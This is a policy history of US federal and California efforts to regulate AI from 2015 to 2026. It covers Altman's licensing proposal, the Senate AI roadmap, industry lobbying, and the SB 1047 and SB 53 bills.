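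Academic opinion was similar. In September 2016 a panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI had no clear definition and its risks varied from one field to another. It recommended more technical expertise in government and more funding for research on AI's social effects. Calo, who sat on the panel, had proposed a commission that would not have regulated AI in general either.

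The council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and recommended a steady increase. It asked much less of companies, saying that industry "should work with government" to keep it updated on progress, including whether major milestones were likely soon. Altman's 2015 post had proposed similar reporting, but as a duty to a regulator. The council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, which would weaken a voluntary arrangement.

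The council expected AI as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks to be at least decades away, and it thought the concerns about superintelligent machines that had moved Musk and Altman should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified: dealing with present risks to safety, security and privacy, and investing in research on long-term risks. That argument holds for research, which is useful either way, but is less convincing for legal authority. A legislature may need years to create an agency, and the agency needs more years to hire people who understand the technology, so somebody who thought the concerns had even a modest chance of being right would have wanted to start early.

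A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set seven priorities for federal research, including the safety and security of AI systems. The World Economic Forum (2016) quoted the plan's statement that researchers "must learn how to design these systems" so that people can understand their decisions and check them for bias. This statement applied to researchers, and no rule barred companies from selling systems that people could not understand.

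### Musk's 2017 speech and the replies

Musk returned to the subject on 15 July 2017, when he told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He asked for a regulatory agency that would first study what developers were doing and then have the authority to write rules.

Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". His company had an obvious interest in whether AI was regulated. Rodney Brooks, a robotics entrepreneur, and Oren Etzioni, who ran a non-profit AI institute, gave two of the more substantial replies. Both had served on the AI100 panel.

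Brooks told the news site TechCrunch that a regulation has to change something, and asked, "what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" It was a fair question for Musk, who had not named a rule, but Scherer had answered it the year before by proposing source code disclosure and safety testing. Etzioni, writing in the *New York Times* that September, wanted government to regulate the effects of AI systems instead of the field itself. He proposed rules of his own, including one requiring an AI system to disclose that it is not human, so he was not calling for research in place of law.

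The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, opposed advance approval on economic grounds. It argued that if innovators needed permission from several regulators before deploying an algorithm, they would innovate more slowly and might never build technologies that could have reduced inequality. This is a real drawback of Tutt's design, but it is a weaker objection to a duty to report, which would not delay deployment.

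### What OpenAI asked for in 2018

OpenAI had the chance to put its own requests to Congress in April 2018, when Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, testified before a House subcommittee. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described the risks as substantial enough to deserve government attention. He did not ask for a regulator. He asked for:

- more dialogue between officials and researchers about ethical norms;
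- more funded PhD places, along with retraining for workers and money for university start-ups;
- more government competitions, and long-term funding to measure AI progress, perhaps led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and standards.

Clark favored starting with norms because AI software spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers, so traditional controls did not seem to apply. He thought norms that researchers had already agreed on could become "templates for law" and might spare the country "reactive regulation". He said research on biased algorithms had usually led operators to fix their systems without "hard laws". These arguments are respectable and leave room for later regulation, but Clark named no date or finding that would prompt it.

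Clark's section on measurement is harder to reconcile with the absence of a regulator. He complained that nobody outside the self-driving car companies knew how fast they were progressing, because the companies kept their performance figures secret. A reporting law would make them disclose those figures, whereas they could still withhold them from a competition or a better-funded NIST.

The requests also served OpenAI's interests, because it needed staff. Clark reported that the University of California, Berkeley, had received 2,229 applications for AI doctorates in 2018 and admitted 46 students, while companies were hiring people away from universities. More fellowships would have helped universities and the public as well as OpenAI, so the benefit to OpenAI is weak evidence that self-interest motivated the requests.

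Three years after Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a new regulator, Clark testified for OpenAI and asked for PhD funding. He had a good opportunity to repeat Altman's request but did not. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had replaced one proposal with the other, because Altman wrote his 2015 post before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI had not publicly asked for an agency.

### Congress and the budget office

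The first notable AI bill in Congress, the FUTURE of AI Act of December 2017, would have created only a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce, and it did not pass. Its sponsors wanted to understand AI before going further, as reflected in the bill's full title, which began "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution".

Under President Trump, the White House discouraged new rules more actively. In November 2020 Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued guidance on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. He told them to avoid measures that needlessly hampered innovation and to consider alternatives such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards. The guidance covered only "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks, and excluded general AI as theoretical. Agencies therefore received no instructions about the kind of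 system that had prompted the calls for an AI agency.

Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act on 1 January 2021, as part of the annual defence bill. The act authorised five-year funding of about $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy and $390 million for NIST, although Congress still had to appropriate the money. It set up a coordinating office in the White House and an advisory committee much like the one in the 2017 bill. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

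| Measure | Research money | Duties on companies | Reason for not regulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Future*, 2016 | Recommended a steady increase | None; asked them to share news of progress | Existing regulators could adapt |
| *Strategic Plan*, 2016 | Set priorities but provided no money | None | None; it dealt with research |
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 (not passed) | None | None | Government needed advice first |
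| Budget office guidance, 2020 | None | None; it restrained agencies | Rules could slow innovation |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | About $6.3 billion authorised | None; a voluntary framework | None stated |

The 2021 law's drafters never included a regulator, so no one had to remove one. Binding rules were proposed in a separate bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have had the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess their high-risk automated systems for bias and other harms. That bill died in committee. The result was much like partial survival, since Congress passed the research bill but not the oversight bill, but no one had to trade one for the other.

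### How the defence of this course looks in 2026

Officials and researchers had three main reasons for doing without an AI agency: the systems were weak, lawyers could not define AI, and existing agencies covered most of its uses.

The weakness of AI systems was a good reason not to create an agency in 2016, but it no longer is. The council had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. They named a single system that could handle many loosely structured tasks, a single method that could do the work of several, and learning that carried over from one problem to another. Today's general-purpose models have arguably reached the last two milestones and much of the first. The council had recommended that a subcommittee watch for such milestones and report to senior officials, but it didn't specify what should happen once they were reached. Tutt had warned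 that AI could go from "too soon" to regulate to "too late" with hardly any time in between.

The problem of definition is only partly solved. Scherer thought AI so hard to define that he left the task to his proposed agency, subject to approval by the legislature. Broad definitions still cover too much. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a recent Senate bill would cover software that uses algorithms to make or assist in decisions, which could include many ordinary programs. But a law aimed at the most powerful models does not have to define intelligence. Another Future of Life Institute model bill, from July 2026, counts a company as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a number the drafters left in brackets for legislators to change.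 Although the threshold is crude and a developer may find a way to build a dangerous model with less computing, an official can check whether a company has passed it.

The argument that existing agencies could regulate AI has held up best. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration brought in binding rules for small commercial drones that required a licensed operator and banned flights over people, and no AI agency could have done this better. The same approach still makes sense for cars and medical devices, but it works less well for a model sold before anyone has decided what to use it for. Tutt had objected that two agencies might regulate the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that policymakers are increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular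 applications. A chatbot that gives medical advice and also writes industrial control software may concern several regulators, none of which is responsible for examining the model as a whole.

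## The 2023 call for an agency to license AI models, and the Senate's $32 billion research plan

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for the regulator he had proposed on his blog eight years earlier. He was now chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November, and was testifying to a Judiciary subcommittee whose members regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media. A year later, four other senators published an AI plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending and did not propose a licensing agency.

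### A licence that an agency could revoke

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to name two or three reforms in plain English. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman asked for three things:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
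2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example to check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman's 2023 proposal was firmer than his 2015 post, which named no penalty. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, Altman agreed that it clearly should. He also left out research funding, the fourth of his five points in 2015.

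The proposal's weak part was its threshold for requiring a licence. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected in the future, not for models with 2023 capabilities. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4, its best model at the time, without a licence. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was looser still and offered registration as an alternative to licensing. A high threshold is defensible if current models are not very dangerous, but it also meant the proposal would put little burden on OpenAI in the short run.

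The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think the country needed one. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to make companies assess the impact of those uses. Gary Marcus, an academic cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted the toughest regulator of the three witnesses. He asked for a safety review like the one for new drugs and a monitoring agency that could recall products. He was also the only witness whose three reforms included research funding, which he wanted for work on making AI trustworthy.

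Senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing included Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, joined the call for licensing on 25 May with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that a new agency license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. He also supported a national computing resource for academic researchers.

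On 8 September Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework went further than Altman's proposal because it would have covered a product already on sale. Smith welcomed it when he testified to the subcommittee four days later.

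### Nine forums and a spending target

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, was running a separate process. He had formed a working group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, after briefings that *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes as off-the-record. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the whole process "months of closed-door meetings".

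More than 150 experts took part in the forums. The first, on 13 September, had 31 participants. Fifteen of them worked for technology companies at the time, including Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The others included three union leaders, several civil rights advocates and one university researcher. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI and that everyone had raised a hand. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee. Raising a hand did not commit anyone to a particular kind of regulation, because Altman's licensing agency and IBM's rules for particular uses would both give government a role.

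*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, released by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group on 15 May 2024, urged Congress to raise annual spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion "as soon as possible", and to use emergency spending bills to close the gap. The target was roughly 25 times the yearly average that Congress had authorised in the National AI Initiative Act three years earlier.

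The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the commission's members came from industry and academia. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Schmidt and the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, both attended the first forum. Their attendance was legitimate, since few people had studied the subject for longer, but companies that would compete for some of the money had helped set the target.

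The senators proposed nothing on licensing. They encouraged companies to test their systems and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", which would leave the industry to write the standards and each company to decide whether to follow them. They asked Senate committees to consider a risk regime based on what AI systems can do, and to work out what circumstances would justify requiring evaluation before release. An answer to that last request could have established when evaluation would be mandatory, but no committee had to give one, and the senators set no deadline.

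The senators supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, wanted regulators to have the information needed to enforce existing law, and suggested considering a ban on social scoring, in which a government uses AI to rate its citizens. But they were much more precise about spending, for which they gave an annual figure, named programmes and cited bills by number. On the regulation of powerful models, they mostly asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "investigate".

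The senators' method helps explain this. They looked for areas of consensus among participants who included Altman, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna and, at the second forum, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a fierce opponent of AI regulation. A licensing agency could not win consensus in that group, but almost none of the participants had a reason to object to research funding. Requiring agreement gave every invited opponent something close to a veto, so no one had to lobby for the weaker outcome.

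### The reception, and the reply

Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected responses to the plan. Most were hostile, but Krishna praised it, which was consistent with IBM's opposition to a new agency in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. It and other organisations published a "shadow report" objecting to the industry's influence on the forums and to the amount of public money on offer.

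Business groups welcomed the plan. In *Schumer Releases AI Policy Roadmap* (2024), the technology trade group Chamber of Progress called it a smart approach and praised its support for public computing. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations and said many matched what the Chamber had long championed.

Schumer answered those who wanted more by saying that legislation was "going to be done by the committees", FedScoop reported. He was right about procedure, since an informal group of four senators cannot write law for the Senate. But the Congress had less than eight months left, with an election before it ended, so a committee starting from a request to "consider" a risk regime had very little time to pass one.

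Blumenthal and Hawley continued to pursue regulation separately from the Senate's leadership. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers their series of oversight hearings, which ran into 2024 and included one with industry insiders. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they first took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. They had not given up their demand for regulation in return for research money. But the leadership had built its plan around other people's proposals, and binding oversight still had only minority support.

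### How companies could have shaped the result

The best evidence on industry influence in this period comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). In January and February 2024, after the forums and before the plan, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, mostly American, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

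| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts raised it | What it meant in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Framing AI as a race with China, or safety as the enemy of innovation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding university laboratories, which depend on companies for computing |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding facts about training data and models |

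These figures measure the experts' concerns, so a larger number does not mean that a channel changed more laws. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal referrals. Still, the emphasis on agenda-setting fits the Senate forums, where companies could influence which options seemed reasonable without asking for anything improper. Wei and colleagues also list voluntary commitments as a form of agenda-setting, because such commitments can become the starting point for regulation, but add that this isn't always harmful.

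Wei and colleagues report one interviewee's account that Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first forum. However, the senators' own list of participants shows two people each from Google, Meta and Palantir as well. The aide's move may still have mattered, but the guest list doesn't prove that it did.

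Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn that the accusation is premature while the debate continues. Their definition of capture requires an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The Senate plan might meet the first condition if licensing was needed, but nobody has shown that companies caused the plan to leave it out.

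Wei and colleagues recommend protecting government from industry influence through public AI infrastructure, research funding that does not come from companies, and more technical expertise in government. They also cite a case for fully funding NIST, the federal standards laboratory. The Senate plan included money for similar things. Public research spending can therefore weaken the industry's control over knowledge, even when companies have asked for that spending, as long as someone outside the industry directs the work.

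### Computers for universities and a testing institute

Companies particularly supported two of the plan's requests. One was for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and software for researchers who cannot afford their own. A federal task force had proposed it in January 2023 at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later. The senators asked Congress to authorise the full version by passing the CREATE AI Act.

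A university that relies on a company's computers may end up studying what is useful to the company, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Whether the resource solves this problem depends on who supplies its computers. Nvidia promised $30 million in contributions to the pilot and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, so scientists were still partly relying on the firms whose products they might want to examine. A publicly funded version would reduce that dependence, but it would still buy a lot of equipment and cloud time from the same suppliers.

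The other request was for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST in November 2023 to develop tests for advanced models. Congress gave it up to $10 million in March 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, signed agreements letting the institute test their models before and after release. In October, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to establish the institute permanently in law and fund it.

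While OpenAI was still negotiating its agreement, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) published a letter asking Altman whether OpenAI would give the institute "the authority to delay or halt the release of a model". OpenAI could not, because NIST is a measurement laboratory and no statute allowed the institute to license models. A contract would bind only the company that signed it, and only for as long as that company remained willing. If the institute had found that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, it could have told the developer and other officials, but it could not have stopped the model's release.

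That is why the October 2024 letter counts as a request for research, though a valuable one. Altman's second request in 2023 was for tests that models must pass, and somebody had to invent them. The institute could have designed them for a licensing agency, as a laboratory designs crash tests for a car regulator. Its supporters could also have asked Congress to require another agency to act when a model failed a test, but they asked only for the institute.

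The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 used a defence production law to require developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. By then the previous Congress had ended without passing the CREATE AI Act or giving the institute its own statute. Spending of $32 billion a year was no closer either. BABL AI's *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post with a later update, described it as still "aspirational" in the summer of 2025.

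Congress enacted neither the licensing agency nor the main research programmes. The AI Safety Institute was easy to redirect because no statute had established it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing.

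### Altman's second testimony

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race". He told senators that American success would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). When Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union into a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a marked shift for some of the industry's leaders and reported that Altman, Smith of Microsoft and two other executives had urged a hands-off approach.

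Cruz's question was loaded, and the EU's AI law does not require general-purpose models to get government approval before release. Altman could in principle oppose a European system and still want an American one for the most dangerous models. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and he had asked for licensing two years earlier. Smith had also supported licensing in 2023, so OpenAI was not the only company whose position had changed.

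The change was already visible in March, when companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. *What AI companies want from Trump*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, summarised OpenAI's offer. Companies would voluntarily work with the federal government on national security risks, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and in return would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models. Google also asked for this kind of protection, called *preemption*, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules.

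| Question | Altman's agency, May 2023 | The AI Safety Institute, 2024 | OpenAI's offer, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers above a capability threshold | Nobody, beyond the terms of agreements that companies choose to sign | No developer, but states would lose power over frontier model security |
| Who decides? | A new federal agency | The company decides whether to submit a model | The company decides whether to take part |
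| Can they stop anyone? | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | No | No |
| What is the trigger? | An undefined threshold, and failed safety tests | None | None |
| Who controls the research money? | Not stated | Congress and the Commerce Department | Not stated |

Besides replacing oversight with research, OpenAI's offer asked the federal government to remove binding rules that state legislatures had made or might make. A reasonable argument for preemption is that a model released on the internet reaches every state at once, and fifty different sets of safety tests would cost a lot and add little. That argument is much stronger when a federal rule replaces the state rules, but OpenAI was offering voluntary testing.

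Congress came close to preempting state AI laws without setting a federal standard to replace them. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had pressed Altman in 2023 about paying songwriters, feared the moratorium would undermine her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitation. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

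The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike once he knew he had lost. Still, the vote shows that the companies could not count on getting what they asked for, even from a sympathetic Congress. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how Trump then pursued the same aim without legislation. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states kept their powers unless a judge or Congress took them away.

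### Strategy, a change of mind, or a change of government

OpenAI's later record counts against the most familiar strategic explanation, that it wanted licensing in 2023 to keep out competitors. It had more to protect from rivals in 2025, yet it opposed prior approval that year. Transformer drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's March submission. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman had also told the Senate that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

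Another strategic account, harder to dismiss, is that Altman asked for a regulator because he expected that Congress would not create one, and because asking made OpenAI look responsible. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. That lobbying fits this account, but it also fits Altman's testimony that existing models did not need licences. He had also asked for an agency in 2015, before he had an AI company to promote. No published internal document shows that he expected the 2023 request to fail, so this account remains a suspicion.

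Altman may instead have changed his mind. Two years of releasing models to the public without a catastrophe could have persuaded him that licensing was unnecessary, or the strong model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 could have made delay seem more dangerous. The second explanation is more plausible. In February 2025, OpenAI warned in its safety report on a new research tool that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger had receded. According to Transformer, OpenAI did not mention the risks of AI at all in the five-page introduction to its March submission, which would be odd if the company was explaining a new assessment of them.

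The change of government fits the timing best. In 2023 Altman faced a Democratic chair and senators from both parties who wanted an agency. In 2025 he faced Cruz, and the president had just revoked the main federal rules on AI. An OpenAI employee who posts on social media as Roon defended the March submission by saying the company was "crafting their communication to the audience here". This was one employee's opinion, but it candidly describes what lobbyists do and would also explain Microsoft's shift.

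Politics did not dictate OpenAI's whole answer. Anthropic also wrote to the White House that month, and suggested that developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. This condition was vague, but it kept open the possibility of a legal duty, and OpenAI could have made a similar request. Altman's change of position also cannot explain why the Senate plan of May 2024 left out licensing, because he did not call prior approval disastrous until a year later. OpenAI and Microsoft were still on record in favour of licensing when the working group dropped it.

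## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: the regulator was removed and the public computing plan stayed

On 7 February 2024, three months before the US Senate's working group published its AI plan, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. The bill would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of very large models, created a state office to oversee them and provided for a public computing cluster for research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the computing plan and some of the safety duties but created no new office.

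### What the first version required

The bill's original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill many people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A developer that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to:

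- secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly;
- write a safety protocol that named specific tests and the conditions for a shutdown;
- hold off training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained;
- certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's Attorney General could sue violators for up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

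The reports would have gone to a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have been weaker than the licensing agency Altman had described to the US Senate, because it could not have refused permission to train a model or fined anyone. Its main power would have been over standards. Developers that could not rule out a hazardous capability would have had to "implement all covered guidance", including the division's own, so that guidance would have worked much like regulation. The division would also have accredited outside inspectors, advised the Attorney General on violations and charged fees to cover its costs.

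The research part of the bill was CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. The department would hire consultants to create it, mainly to support research on deploying large models safely and to widen access to computing. This part would take effect only if a state budget funded it.

### How the division left the bill

Legislators restructured the division before they removed it. The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, which runs the state's administration, and put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge. The division lost its power to accredit inspectors but gained the power to change, by regulation, which models the law covered.

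Later that month Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to eliminate the division. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research", so officials might easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic cited its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting but still found ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product. It also complained that the division had a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models.

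Anthropic proposed that each company design and publish its own safety protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only against companies that failed to publish or follow their protocols, lied about them, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice and that shortfall had contributed to it.

Anthropic based this argument on gaps in scientific knowledge, but it was not asking for research funding. It wanted the threat of liability to make companies work out good precautions at their own expense. Like Scherer's certification scheme, the proposal would do little to deter harms too large for a company to pay for, and compensation is a poor remedy for mass casualties.

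In August the committee removed the division. The tasks the July text gave the division can be compared with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed.

| The division's task in July | In the bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Receive compliance and incident reports | Moved to the Attorney General |
| Write safety guidance for developers | Moved to the Government Operations Agency |
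| Update which models the law covers | Moved to the same agency |
| Give guidance on auditing developers | Moved to the same agency, which would issue binding rules for audits |
| Publish summaries of developers' reports | Deleted; developers would publish redacted protocols and audits |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Deleted |
| Advise the governor on AI emergencies | Deleted |
| Charge fees | Deleted |

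The bill therefore lost its dedicated office but kept a good deal of regulatory power, and the state gained more power over audits. The bill also kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the agency's rules and guidance. Wiener defended the change by saying that the Attorney General had always been the enforcer, as the February text shows. Still, the deleted tasks would have given the state a staff whose job was to understand what developers reported. Without that staff, the Attorney General would have depended heavily on auditors hired by the developers.

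A less visible amendment, which narrowed when the Attorney General could seek the large penalties, probably mattered more. The July version allowed them for any violation from 2026 onwards. The final text required the violation to cause death, injury, theft or damage to property, or to pose an imminent threat to public safety, although a court could still order a company to comply before any harm occurred. The committee also removed criminal penalties for perjury. Wiener said the amendments had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

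CalCompute shrank too. The final bill had a 14-member consortium that would write a framework for creating a cluster, instead of consultants who would create one.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It had said in advance what would change its mind, and it changed its position after getting roughly half of that, which is some evidence that its doubts were sincere. Anthropic also thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. But it did not specify what would show that the practices were ready, so its position amounts to a postponement without a stated condition for ending it.

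### OpenAI's opposition and two former employees' reply

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. In a letter sent the same day, it argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and that engineers would leave California. The first argument has some merit, since a state has few weapons scientists and no intelligence service.

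The letter then mentioned "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" in Congress and named three that OpenAI supported. They would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, set up shared computing for researchers (the CREATE AI Act), and funded AI education. None would have let an official stop a developer from doing anything. The letter did not mention Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, which would have given officials that power. OpenAI was offering research and education in place of a binding law and calling them regulation.

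William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, replied the next day. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) called the federal proposals "woefully inadequate" because they neither protected whistleblowers nor prevented a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product. They argued that SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, and that such promises were not enough. For example, they said OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures when it released GPT-4 in India.

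They also quoted Altman's promise to "aggressively support all regulation" as proof of a reversal. The quotation is weaker evidence than they suggested, because Altman wrote it in a private email months before OpenAI existed, and the licensing he requested in 2023 was federal. However, they were right not to wait for Congress, as its later inaction showed. According to LAist, Wiener said he would probably not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted.

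### The veto, and a study that led to a law

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and asked a group of experts to help develop them.

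The objection about size is hard to reconcile with Newsom's later signing of SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and puts most of its duties on the biggest companies. A better defence of the veto is that SB 53 demands much less of those companies, so a poorly chosen size threshold does less harm.

The expert group's work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on it. The governor had set no condition that would trigger regulation and could have let the matter drop, but he signed SB 53 less than four months after the report came out. Studying first did not prevent regulation in this case, although SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed.

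### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic had requested that 15-day period in 2024 in place of 72 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

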